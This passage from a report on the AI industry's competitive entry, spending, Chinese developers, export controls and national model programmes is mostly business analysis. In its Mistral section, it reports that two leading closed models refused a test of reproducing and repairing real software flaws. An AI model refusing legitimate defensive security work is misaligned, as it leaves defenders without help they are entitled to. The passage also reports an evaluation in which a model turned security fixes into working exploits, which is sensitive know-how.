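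Work on the first Llama model also seems to have begun before ChatGPT. Meta released it to researchers in February 2023 and reported using 2,048 chips for about five months to develop it, which puts the start in the autumn of 2022. Llama followed DeepMind's Chinchilla results closely, and its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters. Published scaling research was enough to get Meta's researchers to build it.

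ChatGPT and the new image generators led Zuckerberg to set up a second AI group alongside Meta's research lab to build leading models and put them into the company's products. In July 2023, Meta let most companies use Llama 2 commercially for free, which Fortune (2024) describes as the start of a comeback. By July 2024, Llama 3 had mostly caught up with closed models, though Meta later fell behind again.

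Zuckerberg gave his reasons for open weights in a letter that month. His main commercial argument, as quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, was that Meta needed the best technology without depending on "a competitor's closed ecosystem". Zuckerberg had spent years building apps under Apple's rules and did not want another company to have the same power over Meta's AI. Giving the weights away also cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Meta made its money from advertising and had no paid chatbot to protect.

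### Amazon, Anthropic and Ergo

Demand best explains Amazon's entry. When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Amazon had the world's largest cloud business and plenty of machine-learning staff, and the scaling papers had been available for almost three years. But Amazon had trained no public model near the size of GPT-3. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and it added another $4 billion in November 2024.

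Google had invested in Anthropic earlier, putting in about $300 million around the start of 2023 and committing up to $2 billion more that October. Both companies also sold Anthropic computing power, so some of the money would come back to them.

Amazon invested in a frontier developer but also trained its own models, offering Titan from 2023 and the stronger Nova from late 2024. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model and the first it has developed with open weights (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026). *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American company.

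Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo beside those of its rivals. The table shows four of the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the strongest open-weight competitor on most of them, and Anthropic has the best closed model on all four.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public software tasks) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
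| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public science tasks) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |

On DeepSWE, Ergo is within a point of the best closed model, but on long tasks it scores less than a third as much. Amazon considers its private tests fairer because it kept their data out of training. Amazon designed these tests and drew them from its own businesses, yet they still show a wide gap between Ergo and the leaders. On AI SWE, Ergo did beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released that spring and which scored 55.3.

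Ergo competes mainly on speed and price. On AI SWE it averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 a task, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. Amazon also tuned the model for its own chips, which gives customers who like Ergo a reason to rent those chips.

A model like this can win customers without being the best. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* measures this kind of competition by identifying the models that offer the highest quality available at their price. The number of developers with such a model rose from two to eight in three years. The OECD also counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

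### Musk's return with xAI

Elon Musk had wanted control of an AI developer for years before he founded xAI in March 2023, though the timing makes it look like a response to ChatGPT. He tried to bring OpenAI under his car company, Tesla, before leaving OpenAI's board in 2018. In late 2022, after learning of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, he texted Altman to call it "a bait and switch". He told a court in 2026 that the deal had convinced him that OpenAI was abandoning its charitable mission.

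Musk may have wanted a new company more because of a personal quarrel and an old ambition than because of scaling results or consumer demand, but those motives do not explain why other people funded xAI. In May 2024 it raised $6 billion, when it was little more than a year old and had far less revenue than OpenAI. By then, investors could see what such a company would buy with the money and what customers might pay for the result. In February 2025, less than two years after its founding, xAI released Grok-3, which took far more computing to train than GPT-4. The company has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

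### Why cloud companies had extra reasons to enter

A startup that wants to train a frontier model first has to find a data centre. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had data centres, along with the engineers to run them, power contracts and standing orders with chipmakers. The three largest cloud providers held 74% of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD brief. If a model failed, these companies would lose some computing time and salaries, but they could quickly rent the same chips to someone else.

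They could also profit from a rival's success. Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI* cites reports that OpenAI spent up to $23 billion on Microsoft's servers between 2023 and 2025. That is more than Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, although the servers were expensive for Microsoft to run. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary storage and networking.

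A cloud company has reasons to train its own models even though it could just sell computing power to the companies that do. One reason is that a large customer can leave. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that OpenAI can now send its cloud business to other providers, and that by the spring of 2026 Amazon was selling access to OpenAI's models. A cloud company with a good model of its own has something to sell if its partner leaves or raises prices. The OECD adds a less welcome reason, which is that a company selling both cloud services and models can favour its own products or bundle them together.

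The cloud companies also feared for their existing businesses. Google worried about search, and Microsoft about Office and its other business software. Google's fear has only partly come true so far. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that search revenue still grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.4 billion, after growing 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Some investors blamed AI for the slowdown, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in a day. AI may have hurt search, but it was helping Google Cloud, whose revenue more than doubled in the same quarter.

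Meta fits this pattern less well. It had huge data centres in 2022 but used them for its own apps rather than renting them out, so it could not fall back on cloud customers if its models failed.

### How much they spent

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reported roughly $150 billion of combined capital spending (on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) in 2022 and about the same in 2023. The large increases began in 2024, when the total reached about $250 billion. Some delay was unavoidable because chips were scarce in 2023 and data centres take time to build. The delay also fits the idea that ChatGPT's popularity changed these companies' plans, but that they wanted to see paying customers before committing hundreds of billions of dollars.

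According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. That forecast is already too low. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Charles Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the plans of four companies and gets $720–740 billion.

| Company | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
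| Amazon | $79 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Fitzgerald estimated Microsoft's January figure, and the companies provided the others. The four companies together spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. All four expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars.

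These companies could pay for new data centres out of their profits, so cheap borrowing explains little of the early growth. As late as the autumn of 2025, the four had $209 billion a year left over after capital spending. A year later they had $62 billion, and Amazon, Google and Meta were each spending more cash in a quarter than they took in. Further growth will depend much more on lenders and on shareholders' patience.

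These totals are a poor measure of how hard each company is trying to build the best model. Amazon spends the most of the four and has never had the leading model. About 65% of its third-quarter spending went to its cloud division, whose customers include Anthropic and many companies that don't train models. Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work in data centres whose costs appear in other companies' accounts.

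### Whether the spending is a bid for advanced AI

A sceptic could say that most of this money protects existing businesses and has little to do with building advanced AI. Zuckerberg bought chips to compete with TikTok, Nadella feared Microsoft would become another IBM, and Google acted when it saw a threat to its advertising business. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence on earnings calls, and in October 2026 those at Amazon and Google didn't mention it at all. This is weak evidence about what the companies' researchers want, since executives on those calls talk mostly about revenue, but it suggests how the companies justify the spending.

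Meta set out to improve its products and ended up pursuing much the same technology as OpenAI. At first its new AI group wanted assistants that could chat with customers or help people use its apps, and it was unclear whether this needed anything like general intelligence. Meta gave coding a low priority in Llama 2 because few people would ask WhatsApp to write a program. It then found that training on code made a model reason more carefully about other subjects too. Customer-service assistants also needed to reason, since customers often don't know exactly what to ask for. Zuckerberg concluded that if a competitor solved reasoning, Meta's simpler chatbot would look "lame", and that "we've got to solve general intelligence".

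The chips can also be switched between uses. Those that Zuckerberg ordered as a reserve in 2022 were available for Llama, and a company that already has data centres for adverts or office software can use some of that capacity for a large training run much faster than a newcomer can build a data centre.

But a company's motive still affects how much of its computing goes into such a run. In April 2024 Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips by the end of the year. Its two clusters for training the largest models had 22,000 to 24,000 each, together about 13% of that total. Meta used much of the rest to recommend videos, rank posts and answer users' questions. Counting the whole fleet as Meta's bid for advanced AI would have overestimated that bid several times over.

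A company defending an existing business also doesn't need to have the best model. Google can protect search with a model about as good as OpenAI's, and Amazon can keep cloud customers with one that is cheaper and somewhat worse. Such companies still shorten the leader's lead if they stay close behind. But they are less dependable rivals than a company like OpenAI, because they can buy the technology from someone else. Microsoft did this in 2019, and for several years it relied mostly on OpenAI's models, even though it also helped build Megatron-Turing.

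## 2021–2026: How Chinese companies entered and kept close

Chinese organisations were training very large language models within a year of the GPT-3 paper, well before ChatGPT. In April 2021 the telecoms company Huawei and its partners, including a state-backed laboratory, announced PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters. It was slightly larger than GPT-3 but trained on much less text. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper is the first item in the PanGu-α paper's reference list.

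Two months later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-funded institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The comparison is misleading because Wu Dao had a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called experts, so it needs far less compute than its size suggests.

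*GLM-130B* (2022) was a closer match for GPT-3. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a company that grew out of the university, trained the 130-billion-parameter model on about 400 billion tokens of English and Chinese, which takes almost exactly as much compute as training GPT-3. They released the weights and published an appendix on both their failures and successes.

These projects suggest that published results drew in Chinese developers before anyone had a hit product. But public money supported all three, so they also fit the view that national policy was a major reason these developers entered the field.

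### The rush of 2023

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so Chinese companies could see the demand for chatbots without competing with the most popular one. In 2023 they released so many language models that people called the competition the "hundred-model war". Global Neighbours' *China's tech sector catches AI funding fever* reports that only a handful of leading startups remain, and some of the others have stopped pretraining.

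Experienced teams could respond quickly. Zhipu released its first chat model on 14 March 2023 and two newer versions by the end of October, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026).

| Developer (models) | Origin | Main source of money | Release policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Online shopping and cloud company | Its own profits | Mostly open weights |
| ByteDance (Seed, Doubao) | Owner of TikTok | Its own profits | Best models closed |
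| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Owner of the messaging app WeChat | Its own profits | Some open weights |
| Baidu (Ernie) | Search company | Its own profits | Closed at first, some open since 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Started by the owner of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023 | High-Flyer, later outside investors | Open weights |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | Tsinghua University, 2019 | Private and state-backed investors; share listing in January 2026 | Mostly open weights |
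| Moonshot (Kimi) | Startup founded in 2023 | Investors, including Alibaba | Open weights since 2025 |
| MiniMax | Startup founded in 2021 | Investors; share listing in January 2026 | Mostly open weights since 2025 |

Judging by funding sources, government policy seems to matter more for China's chip supply than for who trains models. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that state-owned funds and related bodies supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report. In chips and servers, state-linked investors supplied 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14%. Among the eight developers in the table, four could pay for models out of their existing businesses, and DeepSeek started with a hedge fund's money.

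Most investors in the startups came late. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025, then 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. By then the startups' models were well known and their revenue was growing fast, so the 2026 funding looks much more like a response to visible success than a bet on scaling papers.

### Competing with less computing power

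Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with roughly $800 billion for data centres in the United States. Some costs are lower for Chinese developers, such as AI engineers' pay, which is about $57,000 a year in China according to Fortune (2026), but lower salaries can't make up for a difference of that size in chips.

A more important saving came from the design of the models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for each token. Only the parameters in use count towards training compute, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as many.

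*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token and performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. Meta used 30.8 million chip hours for training and DeepSeek used 2.8 million, a ratio of 11 to 1. Meta also used about 12 times as many operations, so nearly all of DeepSeek's saving came from doing fewer operations per token rather than from getting more operations out of each chip.

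Matching Meta's output per chip was still difficult for DeepSeek because it used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which was faster and saved memory. It also used a technique called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data the model stores about earlier tokens, so the finished model needs less memory to run.

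DeepSeek published these methods, and other Chinese developers built on them. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a design close to DeepSeek-V3's, and Tencent put DeepSeek's models into its own chatbot, Yuanbao. By November 2024, the best Chinese open-weight model had passed the best American one, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025). Each company could start from a rival's best published work and save its own chips for improving on it. But American developers could read the same papers and had more chips to apply them with.

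### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's reported training cost became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model alarmed investors. The figure is for V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage and bases the total cost on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
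|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The hours are believable, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from standard scaling formulas that such a model should take about 2.5 million chip hours. The fair comparison for DeepSeek's cost figure is what Llama 3.1's training would have cost at the same rental price, about $62 million.

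DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier research and its test runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, data collection, and the computing needed to serve users. It doesn't reflect what DeepSeek paid for its hardware, a cluster of 2,048 chips that the company owned. At around $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $60 million.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the test runs added to the cost of DeepSeek-V3. Cottier estimated that all the computing for GPT-3 cost about four times as much as the final run. The same ratio would put DeepSeek-V3 at about $23 million. A company that copies others might need fewer experiments. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the documents that MiniMax and Zhipu published before listing their shares. MiniMax fit the pattern, devoting a relatively large share of its research computing to final training runs, but Zhipu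 did not.

### How far behind they are

Stanford HAI reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on the voting site Arena in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, so the American model should win about 56% of votes between them. Stanford HAI also reports that DeepSeek-R1 was only five points behind the leader in February 2025.

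The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any predicted vote. Arena measures which answers people like, and developers can tune their models to please its voters. Even so, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, no Chinese model had taken and held first place there as of July 2026.

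Lags in months are easier to interpret. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States, because four of the five best open-weight models in August 2026 were Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. But this method leaves ByteDance's closed models out of the Chinese side, so the best Chinese model may be closer to the best American one than these figures suggest.

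Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the estimates in the table. The others come from two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*) and the American centre CAISI.

| Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, averaged over many tests | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
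| General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | Open-weight models generally | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

Public tests may make the lag look too short, since developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Part of that difference may arise because testers often keep their questions private by using outside companies to host open models, and some of these companies run the models badly.

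All these figures measure how long ago the leaders had a follower's current ability. They do not show how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level, which may be longer if the follower is running short of chips. A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in capability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out in June, but its results matched those of models released before those jumps.

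A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### The revenue gap

Chinese developers are much further behind in revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of six leading Chinese firms at about 10% of the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic. The annualised figures below come from 张's Chinese-language account of Epoch AI's findings, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*.

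| Company | Annualised revenue, around September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

These are rough estimates. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports that Rhodium Group's estimate for DeepSeek is only half as large. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models and exclude any benefit AI brings to their advertising and other businesses.

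Open weights explain part of the gap, because anyone with chips can sell access to the model. Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on 26 August 2026 and released the weights the same day. A day later, twelve other companies were selling access. By mid-September there were 26, eight of them charging less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Moonshot has tried to avoid this with Kimi K3, whose licence requires large hosting companies to sign a commercial agreement.

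Chinese consumers also pay little. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's apps had 27.6 million monthly users and 1.77 million paying users. That ratio, about 6%, is close to ChatGPT's, but Chinese subscriptions are cheaper.

Low revenue limits what the Chinese developers can spend, even if many people use their models. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost as much as the six Chinese firms together earn from AI in a year. Zhipu's revenue has grown more than twentyfold since January, so the gap may narrow. For now, the startups depend on investors, while ByteDance and Alibaba depend on income from their older businesses.

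### Chip controls as a test of whether rivals can be kept out

Outsiders can follow a legible scaling path only if they can buy the inputs, and the United States has tried to keep those inputs from China. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips there. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the first limits, but Washington banned that chip too in 2023.

Developers found other ways to get chips. High-Flyer had reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began. Other companies rented restricted chips in foreign data centres, or obtained them despite the ban. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power for roughly a million H100s. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned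 Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using banned chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the rental route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains its main terms:

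- Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

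The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit allows roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek could still have pretrained V3 on 760 of its H800s, which have about the same rating, but it would have taken nearly five months instead of less than two. The largest models of 2026 take many times more compute, so the limit comes much closer to ruling them out.

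Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Suppose each new Moonshot model comes out four months behind the leaders, who keep improving steadily. With releases six months apart, Moonshot's lag would grow from four months to ten before the next model arrives, averaging seven. With releases a year apart, the lag would average ten months.

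### Whether controls slow rivals or make them more efficient

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the best-known testimony that chip controls hurt Chinese companies. In 2024 he said, "Money has never been the problem for us", and named the ban on advanced chips as the problem. He had a reason to want the ban lifted, but he was also admitting a weakness to customers and competitors. More recent evidence comes from Zhipu, which planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The new rule could push that into 2027. The Business Times's sources also blame American developers' defences against distillation, so chips explain only part of the delay.

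Other people think scarcity has made Chinese developers better engineers. BOFIT reports that the controls and tighter financing pushed them to use computing power more efficiently. When GLM-5.5 was late, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size. Zhipu said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The food-delivery company Meituan reported training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began.

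Both effects can be real, since a company short of chips has more reason to save them but still gets less done. It's harder to argue that the controls helped China overall. Mixture-of-experts designs are older than the controls, and every developer wants lower costs, so DeepSeek would probably have found some of its savings anyway. Stronger domestic chips would be a more lasting benefit, but Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* finds that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia.

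The export controls did not prevent entry. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded after October 2022, became two of China's strongest developers. But they used stockpiled chips, weaker chips that were still legal and, at least in Moonshot's case, computing rented abroad, so their success is weak evidence of what a complete cut-off would do. The next few releases will be a better test. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and at Moonshot's usual pace its successor would be due around January 2027.

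## 2023–2026: National model programmes outside the United States and China

The United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Fortune (2026). Governments elsewhere have still funded national champions, meaning companies or programmes intended to give the country its own models. Most of this money came after ChatGPT's release, though a few of the companies are older.

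### Why governments want their own models

If a country's hospitals, banks and army run on a foreign model, the supplier or the supplier's government could withdraw access. Dina (2026) reports in *'Frontier fatalism'* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, complained in October 2026 that a handful of companies in a few countries had the most powerful systems. Even paying customers can't count on having the best model. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's widely used index of model ability, and a week later the firm listed it as unavailable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

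A government worried only about losing access to foreign AI models could download a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody else could switch off. But Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, notes concerns that these models lean towards the Chinese government's views on history and politics.

Language was an earlier motive. Korean made up only about 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, so a Korean company had good reason to think it could do better in its own language. This advantage has shrunk as the leading models have learned more languages.

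Governments also want models they can use for defence and policing without sending secrets to a foreign data centre, and they hope to keep some of the industry's profits and jobs at home. McKinsey forecasts that customers who insist on local control will account for $600 billion of a $1 trillion market for AI services by 2030, according to ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*. This figure, which companies selling "sovereign AI" like to quote, covers much more than training models.

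Some states, such as the United Arab Emirates, run a laboratory themselves. Others, such as France, South Korea and Canada, give money, chips or contracts to private companies that also have ordinary investors and customers. Swiss universities built a public research model on a public supercomputer, mainly so that people could study and build on it.

### The Emirates' state laboratories

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B in September 2023. With 180 billion parameters, it was then the largest open-weight model of its type. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. It used 3.5 trillion tokens of training data, or about 19 per parameter. This is almost exactly the ratio DeepMind had recommended in the Chinchilla paper, so the institute was evidently following published scaling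 research.

Falcon-180B scored about 70% on the MMLU exams, slightly more than Meta's open model Llama 2 but well below the 86% GPT-4 had scored six months earlier. It beat Chinchilla, a model from early 2022, by only about three points despite using 6.5 times as much training compute. In 2024 the institute promised $300 million to a foundation for open models, but its own later models were smaller than Falcon-180B. The largest Falcon 3 had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1, released in 2025, had 34 billion.

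Abu Dhabi's state-funded AI university, MBZUAI, leads a separate project called K2, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The university published its first K2 model in 2024 with the training data and code. K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so it was a weak example of independence. Researchers at ETH Zurich also found that some of its test problems had appeared in its training data. The university then trained K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 12 trillion tokens.

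The Emirates have also invested in leading American developers, which can be easier for a wealthy government than catching up with them. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and the Emirati company G42 is building a very large data centre that OpenAI will use.

### South Korea's contest

In May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, the search company Naver announced South Korea's first large model, HyperCLOVA, which had 204 billion parameters and was trained mostly on Korean text. The government didn't begin its contest for a national model until 2025, so policy can't explain Naver's entry.

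The contest started with five teams, each a group of companies and universities. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated two, including Naver's cloud division, which had used parts of a Qwen model and so failed the independence test. The startup Motif Technologies joined later. In August the ministry eliminated Motif too, leaving teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

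The ministry said that Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, the usual international measure, ranking tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. But that index supplied only 25 of the contest's 100 points. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, explains that the rest came from a Korean test, a panel of experts and ordinary users. Upstage advanced without the top score in any of the five published categories.

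The ministry's choice is reasonable if it wants Korean companies and citizens to use the winning models, but it is harder to defend as a way of reaching the frontier. Motif's score of 47 was also well short of the best. By July 2026 Artificial Analysis had found six developers with scores above 50, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later scored 61, according to The Decoder.

SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its previous version. 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*, report that LG's co-head of research, Lim Woo-hyung, called a much larger model an unavoidable choice because small ones alone could not close the gap with the leading companies. His statement is direct evidence that the scaling path guided a state-backed team, even though the government supplied some of its resources.

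Those means are small. The ministry plans to provide about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from about 768. If one team trained on all 1,000 without a break for six months at 40% of their top speed, it would do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, two-thirds of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4.

### Mistral and the trillion-parameter model

Arthur Mensch of DeepMind and two researchers from Meta, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. France's public investment bank holds a stake, but most of its funding is private. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, led a $2 billion round in September 2025. A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026).

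Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts design with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of which are active for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The previous model, Large 3, had 675 billion parameters and was trained on 3,000 older chips.

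Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It leads on two of the tests the company cites, but only by 0.4 points and one point. In a blind comparison of coding answers, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64% of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%. On Arena's rating scale, losing 78% of contests would mean a gap of about 220 points.

Large 4 did less well on a broader test, the November version of Artificial Analysis' index, where it scored 26 and ranked tenth of the 23 models compared (Maier 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives OpenAI's model 57. Large 4 was weakest in science, where Raschka (2026) calculates that it scored 13 out of 100. The preview scored 38 in October and Motif 3 scored 47 in August, but both were tested before the index was made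 harder, so their higher scores do not show that they were better than Large 4. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that the preview outranked all other models from outside the United States and China but trailed open models from four Chinese developers.

Mistral's Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and repairing real software flaws, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The scores are therefore little evidence of which model is more skilled, but they support Mistral's argument that a company defending its own systems may need a model whose refusals it can control.

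Anyone can run Mistral's Large 4, but companies that sell access to it need a commercial licence. Moonshot has a similar rule for Kimi K3. The licence requirement should protect Mistral from some of the price-cutting that took most of Zhipu's traffic on OpenRouter.

### Apertus and other public models

Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They used up to 4,096 chips in the public supercomputer Alps, for roughly six million chip hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, this chip time would cost about $12 million.

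The Apertus team published the model's data, code and intermediate versions as well as its final weights. It also excluded from the training data any text from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect it, even if they asked after the text was gathered. Few commercial developers accept such limits. Apertus averaged 67.5 on six general language tests, level with the 67.3 of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was 14 months older. These tests include little mathematics or programming, the areas in which the leading models had improved most.

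India, Japan and Saudi Arabia have mixed these approaches:

- **India** set aside about $1.2 billion for AI in 2024 and lent the startup Sarvam 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months. Sarvam presented a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026.
- **Japan** pays for computing time for several companies and universities. Its National Institute of Informatics trained an open model with 172 billion parameters, and the Tokyo startup Sakana AI has raised private money.
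- **Saudi Arabia** has an Arabic model, ALLaM, and a state-owned AI company, Humain, which has also invested $3 billion in xAI.

### Aleph Alpha, from German champion to merger

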